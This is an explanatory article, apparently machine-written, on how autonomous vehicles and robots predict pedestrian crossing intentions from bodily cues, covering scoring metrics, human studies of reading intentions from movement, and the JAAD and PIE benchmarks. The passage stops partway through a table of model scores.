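# Predicting human intentions from bodily cues in autonomous vehicles and robots

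## What it means to predict an intention, and how predictions are scored

Predicting human intentions from bodily cues is a task in computer vision and robotics. A self-driving car or mobile robot observes a person briefly and estimates what that person will do next. The cues are visible features of the body, such as posture, gait, head direction, gaze and gesture. Engineers want these estimates because a machine that reacts only after a person has moved into its path may not have enough room to stop.

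Predicting what a pedestrian intends is different from predicting what she will do or where she will be. Suppose a woman stands at the kerb of a city street while a car comes towards her at 40 km/h. She may intend to cross to the shop opposite but let the car pass first, so that in two seconds she is still standing at the kerb. A man beside her may be waiting for a bus with no thought of crossing, then notice a friend on the far side and run across.

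*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) distinguishes a pedestrian's intention, crossing action and future position. An intention is a state of mind, so it can't be observed directly. A crossing action is an observable event in which the pedestrian crosses in front of the car that carries the camera. The danger to that car depends on the pedestrian's future position relative to it. In the paper's counts from PIE, a set of dashboard-camera videos, human viewers judged that 1,285 of 1,834 pedestrians (70%) intended to cross, while 499 of the 1,781 pedestrians in the action data (28%) crossed in front of the car. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since the viewers judged whether a person wanted to cross the street anywhere and at any time.

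Research papers often don't distinguish intentions from actions. Rasouli and Kotseruba found "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally common in paper titles and texts, and with few exceptions both meant predicting actions. In their review, *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Deep Learning Methods for Urban Scenarios*, Zhang and Berger (2023) choose not to separate the two and note that intentions are hard to label. A published score for "intention" is therefore usually a score for an action. The difference matters in practice because a model can predict one correctly and miss the other. When Rasouli and Kotseruba trained a single model on both tasks, it got both right on 63% of samples, only the action right on 23%, and only the intention right on 11%.

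### From the sensor to the brakes

Most systems make predictions through a chain of programs. Cameras, and often lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), record the scene. A detector draws a box around each person in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes over time into one person's path. Other neural networks estimate the person's pose (the positions of joints and other landmarks) and head direction. A predictor uses some or all of this to estimate the probability that the person will cross, their future positions, or both. A planner then chooses the car's speed and steering. Most of the position-forecasting models that Zhang and Berger reviewed rely on the person's past path and don't use bodily cues.

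An error early in the chain affects every later step. If the detector misses the woman at the kerb, the system cannot track her or predict what she will do. A misplaced box causes a less obvious error. Many systems need her position on the ground, which they can estimate by treating the bottom centre of the box as her feet. When a parked car hides her legs, the bottom of the box moves up the image and she appears to be farther away than she is. Trackers can also swap the identities of two people who pass each other, which *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists among recurrent failures. The predictor then receives the start of one person's walk joined to the end of another's.

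Small measurement errors also grow in a forecast. If two position measurements are 0.4 seconds apart and one is off by 20 centimetres, the estimated speed is off by half a metre per second, and a two-second forecast based on it misses by a metre or more. Pose and head direction come from the pixels inside the box drawn around the person, so a bad crop or a very small image can make a glance at the car look like a glance away. The predictor cannot allow for these errors unless the earlier stages pass on their uncertainty, and often they do not. For example, if a detector assigns 45% to "person" and discards everything below 50%, the predictor receives data showing an empty pavement.

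Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, trace the practice of building these modules separately to the DARPA Grand Challenge of 2004, a race for driverless vehicles. Separate modules make it easier for engineers to find which one failed, but training each on its own task ignores how the next module will use its output. Some newer systems are trained as a whole. They are either a single network that maps sensor data directly to driving actions, which leaves no explicit forecast to inspect, or linked modules that still output a forecast.

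Benchmarks mostly skip the early stages. *RealTraj* (2024) points out that most pedestrian forecasting models are trained and tested on hand-corrected past paths. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model called VISTA on clean paths from a street camera in Oxford, then fed it the output of a real tracker. Its average position error was 1.57 metres, even counting only the best of 20 guesses. Smoothing the tracker's output beforehand reduced the error to 0.69 metres. Training on artificially corrupted paths, with a second model trained on clean paths as a guide, reduced it to 0.56 metres.

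The method gives the predictor both an estimate of the person's position and the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose the tracker has two detections two metres apart, each equally likely to be the right person and each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The variance along the line between them is the average variance of the detections plus the variance of their centres, or 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 square metres. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres, which a single point midway between the detections would not show.

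### What a second is worth

A car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and braking at a constant 6 m/s² stops in about 10 metres (v²/2a) and 1.9 seconds (v/a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. *Reducing Unnecessary Alerts in Pedestrian Protection Systems Based on P2V Communications* (2024) puts a deceleration of 6.03 m/s² within the ability of modern cars. It also takes 1.6 m/s as the highest speed to expect of a pedestrian. At that speed, a person covers about three metres while the car stops, roughly the width of a traffic lane.

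If the woman steps off the kerb when the car is 15 metres away and the brakes take half a second to engage, the car needs nearly 16 metres to stop and is still moving at about 11 km/h when it reaches her. If it had begun responding one second earlier, it would have stopped 10 metres short of her. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a study in which automatic brakes avoided more pedestrian collisions when they acted earlier and with less delay.

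Ordinary emergency braking does not provide that extra second. The Australian Government's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), which reproduces the United Nations rule for such systems, requires a car travelling at 40 km/h on a dry road to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The requirement applies only if the pedestrian is unobstructed and already crossing at up to 5 km/h, and "the situation is unambiguous". The woman at the kerb is standing still, so a system that only extrapolates her current motion will predict that she stays there. An earlier warning has to be based on cues from her body or the setting.

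A car that braked for everyone at a kerb would stop at every bus shelter. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, applies to cars built from September 2029 and includes a test that limits unnecessary braking.

### Why one cue settles little

Whether a cue justifies braking depends on how much it changes the probability of crossing, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The numbers here are invented. Of 1,000 people standing at a kerb, 100 step out in front of the next car and 900 do not, so the base rate of crossing is 10%. Among those who cross, 80% look at the car first. Among those who stay, 40% look too, many of them because they are waiting for it to pass. That makes 80 lookers who cross and 360 who do not:

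P(cross | look) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18

Pedestrians who cross are twice as likely to look as those who don't (80% versus 40%), but a look raises the probability of crossing only from 10% to about 18%. In terms of odds, the look multiplies the initial 1 to 9 by 0.8/0.4 = 2, giving 2 to 9. A cue would have to be nine times as common among crossers as among the rest to make the odds even.

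The probability that a person who looks at the car will cross depends heavily on the base rate. With the 28% base rate that PIE records for crossing in front of the car, the same look would raise the probability to 44%. A model that has learned its base rate in one place can therefore misjudge the same glance in another. Combining several cues can improve the prediction, and methods that infer a person's goal from a series of actions rely on this. A second cue as strong as the look would raise the probability from 18% to 31% if it were independent of the first, but bodily cues seldom are independent. A person who looks at the car has usually turned her head and shoulders as well, and a model that counts all three as separate evidence will be overconfident.

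An 18% chance may still be enough reason to slow down. If a collision is 100 times as bad as slowing needlessly, slowing is the better choice whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. A reliable probability is therefore much more useful to a planner than a yes-or-no prediction.

### Scores for crossing prediction

But researchers usually score crossing predictions as yes or no, counting any probability above 50% as "will cross". So 10% and 18% both become "will not cross", and the look does not change the scored prediction.

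In an invented example, 20 of 100 pedestrians cross. A model predicts that 25 people will cross, and 15 of them do. It therefore raises 10 false alarms, misses 5 crossers and correctly predicts that the other 70 people will not cross. The table compares this model with a baseline that predicts "will not cross" for everyone.

| Score | Calculation | Trained model | Always "will not cross" |
|---|---|---|---|
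| Accuracy | correct predictions / all predictions | 85% | 80% |
| Precision | correct flags / all flags | 60% | undefined |
| Recall | correct flags / all who cross | 75% | 0% |
| F1 | 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and the share of non-crossers passed over | 81% | 50% |

Always answering "will not cross" is only five points less accurate, though it would miss every person who stepped into the road. The same problem occurs in real data. In the test portion of JAAD, another set of dashboard videos, Rasouli and Kotseruba count 3,548 non-crossing samples out of 4,317, so "will not cross" is right 82% of the time. The four trained models they tested there had accuracies of 83 to 86%.

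Always predicting the most common class gives a low F1 score only when crossing is rare. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) used PIE's intention labels, which mark most people as wanting to cross. On these labels, always predicting "will cross" had an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.79 and 0.87 for a published, trained model. The constant prediction had perfect recall because it never missed anyone who wanted to cross, and its precision equaled the proportion of people labeled as wanting to cross.

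The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, exposed the constant answer. The curve plots recall against the share of non-crossers wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold rather than only 0.5. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen crosser scores higher than a randomly chosen non-crosser, with ties counted as half. Suppose two crossers score 0.9 and 0.4, and four non-crossers score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The crosser scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. A constant answer produces only ties, so its AUC is 0.50, as it was in Yao and colleagues' test, where the trained model reached 0.73.

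Average precision uses the same ranking but averages the precision only at each crosser. From the highest score down, precision is 1/1 at the first crosser and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83. (Mean average precision, or mAP, averages this figure over classes.) Adding ten people who score 0.05 and never cross raises the AUC to 0.96 but leaves average precision at 0.83. A high AUC can therefore be due in large part to people who were easy to identify as non-crossers.

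All these scores are calculated on each short clip separately, whereas a car watches the same person continuously. Rasouli and Kotseruba added a stricter measure, which counts a pedestrian as correct only if the model is right on every clip of that pedestrian. On PIE, their best action model scored 91% when accuracy was averaged within each pedestrian, but 80% on the stricter measure. Its predictions switched between yes and no within about two seconds, so a planner that followed them would brake and then release the brakes.

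### Scores for predicted positions

Motion forecasts are scored by their error in metres. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over all future time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. A forecast that misses by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres at three successive steps has an ADE of 0.6 metres and an FDE of 1.1 metres. Wang and colleagues warn that better forecasts do not necessarily mean better driving. One reason is that both measures are averaged over everyone in the data, so a model can improve its ADE by better predicting people walking along the pavement, without changing any of the vehicle's braking decisions.

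Because a person may do several different things, many models predict several futures. Researchers often score these models by the best-of-k error, which is the error of whichever of the k predictions came closest to what happened. With k = 20, the usual names are minADE₂₀ and minFDE₂₀. This measure is reasonable for a model that covers both "crosses" and "waits", but it can also give a very good score to a model whose predictions are mostly wrong. Suppose 19 of the 20 predictions show a pedestrian standing still and one shows her crossing. If she crosses, the error is close to zero, even though 19 predictions supported driving on and the planner could not know in advance which one was right. Zhang and colleagues list several models with an average best-of-20 error of 0.21 metres on a standard pedestrian benchmark.

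A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 occasions on which it gives a 20% chance of crossing, about 20 should end in a crossing. If 40 do, the model understates the danger. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that gives every pedestrian the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which pedestrians are more likely to cross.

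For positions, the equivalent check is coverage, meaning that a region drawn to contain a person with 95% probability should contain her 95% of the time. When Da Silva Martins and colleagues ran VISTA, a forecasting model trained on clean data, on real tracker output, its 95% regions contained the true position only 25.6% of the time. Their noise-aware training raised coverage to 86.2%, but the average region grew from 0.8 to 8 square metres, which leaves much less road for a planner that must avoid these regions. Better coverage does not always require larger regions. For MART, another forecasting model in the same test, coverage rose from 83.3% to 97.5% while the average region shrank from 10.8 to 8.8 square metres.

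## How well people read intentions from movement

People routinely predict what others will do from how they move, and their accuracy gives engineers some idea of what a camera-based system could infer. That accuracy depends on how much the movement differs between intentions and how much of the difference an observer notices. A machine might detect differences that people miss, but no observer can tell two intentions apart from movement alone if both produce the same movement. Human accuracy also matters because the intention labels in the PIE dataset are viewers' judgements.

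### Hiding parts of a pedestrian

In *Pedestrians at the kerb*, Schmidt and Färber (2009) looked for cues that a driver-warning system could use. They showed people videos of natural traffic scenes and asked whether the pedestrian would cross in the next moment. According to Bundeswehr University Munich's *Assistance Systems to Recognize the Behavioral Intention of other Road Users*, they also showed four masked versions, of which one hid the traffic, one the feet, one the heads, and one everything except the pedestrian's position.

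Only the version showing position alone produced more errors than the intact videos. Observers therefore got information from the body that the path did not give them, which counts against forecasting models that use only past positions. Removing just the head or just the feet did not measurably increase errors. Bodily cues tend to occur together, so an observer who loses one can use another. Or each part may have helped slightly, but too little for the experiment to detect.

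People's descriptions of how they judge pedestrians don't establish which cues matter. *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed* (Theisen, Bergen and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2008 study by Schmidt and colleagues in which observers named the cues they had used. Head movements were the most common, at 28% of comments, with locomotion at 24%, traffic at 16%, and legs and feet at 10%. Yet hiding the head in the later experiment did not reliably raise errors.

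Schmidt and Färber also studied how pedestrians decide whether to cross. On a signal, participants chose whether to cross in front of an approaching car or behind it, and they relied on the car's distance rather than its arrival time. A car 50 metres away arrives in 6 seconds at 30 km/h but in 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so a pedestrian who judges by distance leaves herself less time to cross in front of the faster car. A self-driving car can use its own speed to account for this bias when predicting what she will do.

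### The head turns before the pace changes

Theisen and colleagues measured how early each cue appears, which masking experiments don't show. Their 36 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and walked on a treadmill that moves in every direction. Each participant came to 40 virtual roads, and on 36 of them a car approached at a constant 30, 40 or 50 km/h. The researchers started timing when the participant was 5.5 metres from the kerb, just before the car could come into view.

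In the first three seconds, the speed of a person's head turns was a better predictor than walking speed of whether they would cross in front of the car or wait (AUC 0.71 versus 0.64). Between the fifth and sixth seconds, walking speed was an almost perfect predictor (0.99, versus 0.77 for head turning), but people who crossed were stepping into the road around then, having reached the kerb at about 5.5 seconds.

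The direction of a pedestrian's head turns is easy to misread. People who went on to cross tended to look away from the car once they had seen it, to check the other side of the road, while those who waited mostly kept watching the car. A long look at an approaching car therefore suggested that a person would wait, but a single frame of someone facing the car could come from either case, so a predictor needs the order of the glances.

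The street in this experiment was much simpler than a real one, with no other traffic and a car that never reacted to the pedestrian. People walked at only 3.4 km/h and took about twice as long to stop as they do in real traffic, because the treadmill kept carrying them back to its centre. The advantage of head turning in the early seconds was not statistically significant under some ways of smoothing the data. The headset recorded head angle directly, whereas the camera methods from 2014 and 2015 that Theisen and colleagues cite were off by about 20 degrees on average.

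Theisen and colleagues cite a motion-capture study of pedestrians taking their first step from a standstill. The head and shoulders moved forward 0.8 seconds before the ankle, the hip 0.6 seconds before and the knee 0.3 seconds before. A system that detected this forward lean would gain most of the extra second that ordinary emergency braking lacks. A car at 40 km/h covers about nine metres in 0.8 seconds.

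### Reaching for a bottle

In a laboratory, researchers know what people intend because they assign the intention, which they can't observe on a street. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) asked 17 people to reach for a glass bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Nine infrared cameras tracked reflective markers on the hand. From these recordings, the team calculated 16 features at ten points during the reach: the wrist's speed, height and sideways position, the gap between thumb and index finger, and 12 numbers for the position and tilt of the thumb, the index finger and the back of the hand.

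A linear classifier correctly identified the intention behind 92.3% of movements left out of its training. It adds up the features, using weights that separate the two kinds of reach as much as possible. Such a test normally keeps other reaches by the same person in the training set, so the classifier might do worse on people it wasn't trained on.

New participants then watched ordinary videos of the reaches, filmed from the side, and chose "drink" or "pour". Every clip stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. The first experiment drew on half of the recordings. Its 18 observers saw the 100 movements closest to the average drinking or pouring reach, and their mean AUC was 0.61. In the second experiment, 17 observers saw all 256 movements in the same half. Their AUC was 0.53 and they were right 51.9% of the time. Cavallo and colleagues could not distinguish either result from guessing.

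For the third experiment, the team used a decision tree it had trained on the first group's answers, so the tree predicted what an observer would say rather than what the actor intended. The height of the wrist 70% of the way through the reach mattered most, and a wrist below about 14 centimetres made "pour" a more likely answer. The team then used the tree to select 100 movements that people should find easy to read, all from the unused half. The tree predicted that observers would identify 69.7% correctly, and 17 new observers identified 67.7%. Observers evidently use particular features of a movement, and researchers can estimate in advance how readable a movement will be, but the 67.7% applies only to movements selected for being easy to read.

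Bayes' rule converts these accuracies into the factor by which an answer changes the odds of an intention. If both kinds of error are equally common, an answer from someone who is right 67.7% of the time multiplies the odds of the intention they name by 0.677/0.323, or about 2.1. The last column of the table applies each factor to an intention that one person in ten has.

| Who judged the reach | Correct | Odds multiplied by | A 10% chance becomes |
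|---|---|---|---|
| Observers, all 256 movements | 51.9% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Observers, 100 readable movements | 67.7% | 2.1 | 19% |
| Classifier using measured features | 92.3% | 12 | 57% |

Even with the easiest clips, then, a rare intention would still be unlikely after a person said they saw it. The classifier's answer would make it more likely than not, but the classifier had data from markers on the hand and nine cameras around the table, which no car will have for a pedestrian 30 metres away.

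A more natural view of the actor does not necessarily help observers read intentions. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, filmed four actors from across a table as they picked up a cup to drink from it or to put it somewhere else. The videos showed the whole upper body, but a hat hid the eyes so that gaze could not reveal the intention. In the first experiment, 30 observers had a median accuracy of 50.8%. In the second, which the researchers registered in advance, 49 observers averaged 46.9%, strong evidence that they did no better than chance.

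### Information in the movement and information an observer uses

Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the actors' movements, so they could not tell whether the intention left no trace in them or left one that the observers missed. *The visible face of intention* (2014) had already warned against confusing these two possibilities. In one of its examples, expert badminton players use an opponent's movements before the racquet hits the shuttlecock to predict how deep the shot will go, while weaker players miss these cues.

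Later work by Cristina Becchio's group, which ran the bottle experiments, distinguishes encoding, the information about intention that a movement contains, from readout, how a particular observer interprets it. Researchers can estimate both for a single movement. One model predicts the actor's intention from the measured features, and another predicts the observer's answer from the same features. By comparing the weights in the two models, researchers can tell whether an observer relies on an informative feature, ignores it, or takes it as evidence for the wrong intention.

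A group's average score can't show whether its members use a particular cue. Suppose the wrist is low in 80% of reaches made to pour and high in 80% of reaches made to drink. An observer who takes a low wrist to mean pouring and a high one to mean drinking scores 80%. One who does the reverse scores 20%, and one who ignores the wrist scores 50%. A group split evenly between the first two kinds of observer also averages 50%, although everyone in it uses the wrist.

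Observers in Rutkowska and colleagues' second experiment scored 46.9%, about three standard errors below 50% and lower than guessing would usually produce. They may have noticed a real difference between the reaches and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. But the experiment used 64 clips of four actors, so a few misleading movements could have produced the same result.

People read intentions fairly well when the movements fit the rules they use. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018), a brain-imaging study of the same two grasps, observers correctly identified 74% of the drinking reaches and 73% of the pouring reaches. These scores were close to a tree model's predictions. In the 2016 experiments, the tree model had predicted similar scores only for the 100 clips it identified as readable.

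Intentions are hard to read partly because people carry out the same intention in different ways. *Doing It Your Way* (2016) sorted reaches for a bottle by their measured features and found three styles of reaching to pour, three to drink and two to put the bottle in a box. The most common pouring style accounted for 44% of pouring reaches, so an observer who expected only that style would find most pouring reaches unfamiliar. *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding* (De Marco, Scalona and colleagues, 2020) found that people read an intention more easily when the actor moves the way they do. A learned model may likewise be less accurate for people who walk or stand differently from those in its training data.

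The limits on how well people read intentions from movement need not apply to machines. *What Will I Do Next?* (2017) used video of the start of a grasp, without information about the setting, to predict whether a person would drink from a bottle, pour from it, pass it on or put it in a box.

### One movement, several intentions

Jacob and Jeannerod (2005) raised an older philosophical objection to reading intentions from movement at all. In *The motor theory of social cognition*, they criticized the theory that an observer understands another person's act by simulating the movement in her own motor system. That theory is based on mirror neurons, brain cells first discovered in macaques that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches the same act. They argued that such simulation is neither sufficient nor necessary for working out what another person has in mind.

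Their best-known example, as Cavallo and colleagues retell it, is a man in a white coat who holds a scalpel to someone's chest. He may be Dr Jekyll, about to perform a life-saving operation, or Mr Hyde, about to commit murder. If both move in the same way, an observer who simulates the movement gets the same result for both and has to learn the intention from something else, such as whether the scene is an operating theatre. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, went further and reversed the order. In his account, the observer first forms an idea of the intention, and the mirror neurons then compute which movement would carry it out.

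Cavallo and colleagues reply that the objection assumes different intentions produce the same movement, which nobody had tested. In their study, reaches to drink and reaches to pour differed before the hand closed on the bottle. They conclude that intentions are more visible in some movements than in others, and that researchers can measure how visible they are. They still think that context narrows the likely intentions before the movement begins, and that the details of the movement then favour one of them.

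The reply refutes the general claim that movement cannot reveal intention, but the bottle is a favourable case because pouring and drinking require different movements after the grasp, and people adjust their grasp to what comes next. Jekyll and Hyde both need to make a cut, so their movements may not differ. An observer can use movement to tell two intentions apart only once those intentions have begun to make the body move differently.

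That restriction matters less for a car than for someone watching the man with the scalpel. The car doesn't have to determine whether a woman is crossing to reach a shop or a friend, because she will be in its path either way. But it must distinguish a woman waiting for a gap in the traffic from a man waiting for a bus, and the two may stand exactly alike until she starts to move. In that case, the bus stop beside him may be a better cue than his posture.

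### What road users show each other

Few pedestrians signal what they intend. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. From a distance, one observer recorded what the pedestrian did and another recorded what the driver did. About 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, as did about 4% of the drivers whose hands the observers could check. No driver honked, and two flashed their headlights.

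The observers also planned to record eye contact, but dropped it after a trial run because they could not tell for certain when it occurred. The study's evidence on eye contact comes instead from a questionnaire that 144 people answered just after crossing. Of these, 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross. Respondents reported relying more on the vehicle's speed and distance than on anything the driver did, although this difference was not statistically significant among the 14 people questioned in Munich.

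Färber (2016), in *Communication and Communication Problems Between Autonomous Vehicles and Human Drivers*, gives eye contact a much larger role. He writes that where there is no marked crossing, pedestrians use it to make sure a driver has seen them, and they expect a driver who looks back to act accordingly. Other studies that Theisen and colleagues cite partly reconcile the two views by finding that drivers stop more often for a pedestrian who looks at them, but that most pedestrians start to cross before they can see the driver's face.

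Lee and colleagues found that 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, but the observers had picked pedestrians whose path suggested they were going to cross. The study therefore has no comparison group of people who meant to stay on the pavement. If 80% of people who meant to stay also looked, a look would multiply the odds of crossing by only 0.89/0.80, or about 1.1.

Slowing down at the kerb is also ambiguous. In Leeds, 169 of 200 pedestrians slowed or stopped, but 77 crossed without stopping, so at least 46 slowed down and then kept going. A car programmed to predict that pedestrians who slow down will wait would have been wrong about them.

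Most of these roads had a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the team avoided rush hour. Lee and colleagues expect more explicit signals where traffic is slower, or where two road users meet at close range and neither has clear priority. On roads like the ones they observed, a machine has to predict most crossings from a person's path, pace, posture and head direction, and from the street layout.

An autonomous car can't ignore gestures altogether, because the few that people make can matter a great deal. Färber gives the example of a police officer directing traffic, whom a car might treat as an ordinary pedestrian. Officers often wave or make rowing motions with their arms instead of using the textbook signals, and human drivers usually understand them from the situation.

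## The JAAD and PIE tests: will this pedestrian cross?

Most models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross learn from two collections of dashboard video, JAAD and PIE, which Amir Rasouli, Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos made at York University in Toronto. Since 2021, researchers have tested dozens of models on these collections under nearly the same rules, and the best now exceed 90% accuracy on PIE. Much of that accuracy comes from using the speed of the car carrying the camera, and little from the pedestrian's posture.

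### Two sets of dashboard video

JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, of streets in North America and Europe in varied weather. It has boxes drawn around 2,786 pedestrians but behaviour labels for only 686. Of these, 495 cross and 191 are about to cross, according to *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* (2021). Researchers usually report separate scores for this group (JAAD-beh) and the full set (JAAD-all), which adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and do not cross. JAAD labels the car as stopped, moving slowly, moving fast, slowing down or speeding up, but does not include its measured speed.

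Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) recorded more than six hours of driving in downtown Toronto for *PIE* (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), all by day and in sunny or overcast weather. They labelled 1,842 pedestrians and followed each for 401 frames on average, or about 13 seconds. The labels for each frame give the person's bounding box, how much of the body is hidden, and whether the person is walking or standing, looking or not, and crossing or not. The team also marked traffic lights, signs, zebra crossings and nearby vehicles, and took the car's exact speed from its diagnostic sensor.

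### Whose intention the label records

PIE also has an intention label for each pedestrian. Rasouli and colleagues thought it infeasible to establish the true intention, which would have required interviewing people on the street, so they asked viewers to judge it from video. Each clip lasted about three seconds, usually stopped 1.5 to 3 seconds before the possible crossing, and had an arrow marking one pedestrian. Viewers answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-step scale. Five people in a laboratory judged all 1,842 clips, and online workers in Canada and the United States supplied ten more answers for each clip. The label is the average answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and then rounded.

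The averages were very consistent. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the average of five laboratory viewers scored 0.97 and the average of ten online viewers scored 0.93. Individual viewers were less reliable. The standard conversion formula (Spearman–Brown) gives a reliability of about 0.87 for a single laboratory viewer and 0.57 for a single online one. 14 of the 15 viewers gave the same answer on only about 17% of clips. Viewers were undecided about, among others, people at the kerb who were busy with a phone or a companion, and people at a bus stop next to a crossing, who might have been waiting for the bus.

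Even when all 15 viewers agree, the label may not match the pedestrian's intention, because they could all misread her in the same way. Her later behaviour is only a partial check on the label. Viewers saw an intention to cross in all but two of the people who then crossed in front of the car. This shows less about their accuracy than it seems to, because they saw the intention in 1,410 of the 1,842 pedestrians (77%). Of those 1,410, 898 did not cross in front of the car. Some presumably let it pass first, and others may never have wanted to cross, but the data don't distinguish the two groups. (Rasouli and Kotseruba's later count gives 70% because it divides the same averages into three bands, with "unsure" in the middle.) A model trained on these labels learns to predict what viewers would say about a pedestrian, much as the decision tree in the bottle experiments learned to predict what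 observers would say about a reach.

JAAD's intention labels are weaker still. Annotators gave "no intention" to every bystander and "intention" to everyone else, and Rasouli and Kotseruba refused to use the labels in their own tests because of the obvious bias. In 2021, Chen, Jing and colleagues published a third dataset, PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent), which allows for people changing their minds. Its labels are still observers' judgements, but the 24 annotators, all drivers, marked how a pedestrian's intention seemed to change during each video and explained their reasons in words.

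### The standard task

Most published scores come from a task that avoids the problem by having models predict actions. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos set the task's rules in a 2021 benchmark, and many papers follow them, including *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025). A model receives 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds of video, and has to predict whether the person will cross in front of the car. The last of these frames comes one to two seconds before the event, which is defined as the first frame of the crossing or, if the person doesn't cross, the last frame in which they are visible.

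These rules make the test easier than driving in one respect. The people who prepare the clips already know when the event happens, but on the road there is no way to know whether a decision is two seconds away or twenty. Crossing and non-crossing clips may also differ in ways unrelated to the pedestrian, since many non-crossing clips will come from just before the car drives past someone, and many crossing clips from a car that has stopped.

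The one-second warning time is also short, only about half of what a car needs to stop from 40 km/h. Of the 40 papers on crossing prediction that Vinkestijn and You (2026) counted in *GLANCE-LT*, only 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead. One model they cite had an F1 score of 0.84 at one second and 0.61 at four.

### How PCPA arrives at a probability

The benchmark came with a model, PCPA (Pedestrian Crossing Prediction with Attention), which later researchers use as a reference. For each of the 16 frames, it takes four inputs: a square image crop showing the pedestrian and some of the surroundings, the corner coordinates of her bounding box, the positions of her joints, and the car's speed. A separate program, OpenPose, estimates the joint positions. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) describes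 how the model combines these inputs, although the paper's version omits speed.

The image crops go through C3D, a network whose filters span time as well as the height and width of the picture. This lets it respond to movements, such as a foot coming forward, as well as to shapes. Another layer condenses its output into a list of numbers.

Box, pose and speed each go to a separate recurrent network called a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which reads the frames in order and keeps a running summary of them. At frame t it computes a new candidate summary c and mixes it with the old summary h:

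hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ cₜ

The network calculates the mixing weight z, a number between 0 and 1, from the new frame and the old summary. A value near 0 leaves the summary almost unchanged, and a value near 1 replaces it. Training determines which inputs produce a high value.

Each of these three branches now has 16 summaries, one per frame. A step called temporal attention gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted sum. This allows the model to draw on a brief turn of the head early in the clip, which the final summary might have lost. A second attention step does the same across the four branches, so that the model can rely more on the images for one pedestrian and more on the box for another. A final layer turns the result into a single score s and then into a probability:

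P(cross) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −1.5 gives 18%.

Training can distort these probabilities. Crossings are the minority in the training data. For example, they make up 995 of the 3,980 sequences in the version of PIE that *Bifold and Semantic Reasoning for Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) used. To stop a model from predicting too few crossings, researchers commonly give the rarer class more weight, as Gesnouin and colleagues did. If crossings are a quarter of the data and count three times as much, a well-fitted model overstates the odds of crossing by a factor of three. It would give a pedestrian with an 18% chance of crossing a probability of about 40%. This doesn't change how pedestrians rank by probability, but a planner would need to correct it.

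### Scores from 2021 to 2026

TrajFusionNet (2025) does not use pose. It first predicts the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed for the next two seconds, then classifies the observed and predicted values together. A second branch processes an image of the street scene with the observed and predicted boxes drawn on it.

*ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) predicts jointly whether each person in view will cross. Suppose a man's own features suggest a 40% chance of crossing and those of the woman beside him suggest 90%. Separate predictions would have only the woman crossing. Another part of the model assesses them as a pair and assigns 85% to both crossing, 10% to only one crossing and 5% to neither. ESIA adds up the negative logarithms of the relevant probabilities for each combination and chooses the one with the lowest total. With equal weights, "both cross" totals about 1.2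 and "only she crosses" about 2.9, so the model predicts that he will cross too. Another term in the sum accounts for the street scene and the car's speed.

The table combines scores listed by Landry and Akhloufi with scores listed by Wu and colleagues. The first row is a baseline that always gives the more common answer. Its accuracy is calculated from the share of pedestrians who cross, which is inferred from the published precision and recall figures.

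| Model | Inputs | PIE: accuracy, F1 | JAAD-all: accuracy, F1 | JAAD-beh: accuracy, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner answer | none | 71%, 0 | 83%, 0 | 63%, 0.77 |
| PCPA (2021) | images, boxes, pose, speed | 86%, 0.78 | 83%, 0.57 | 58%, 0.73 |
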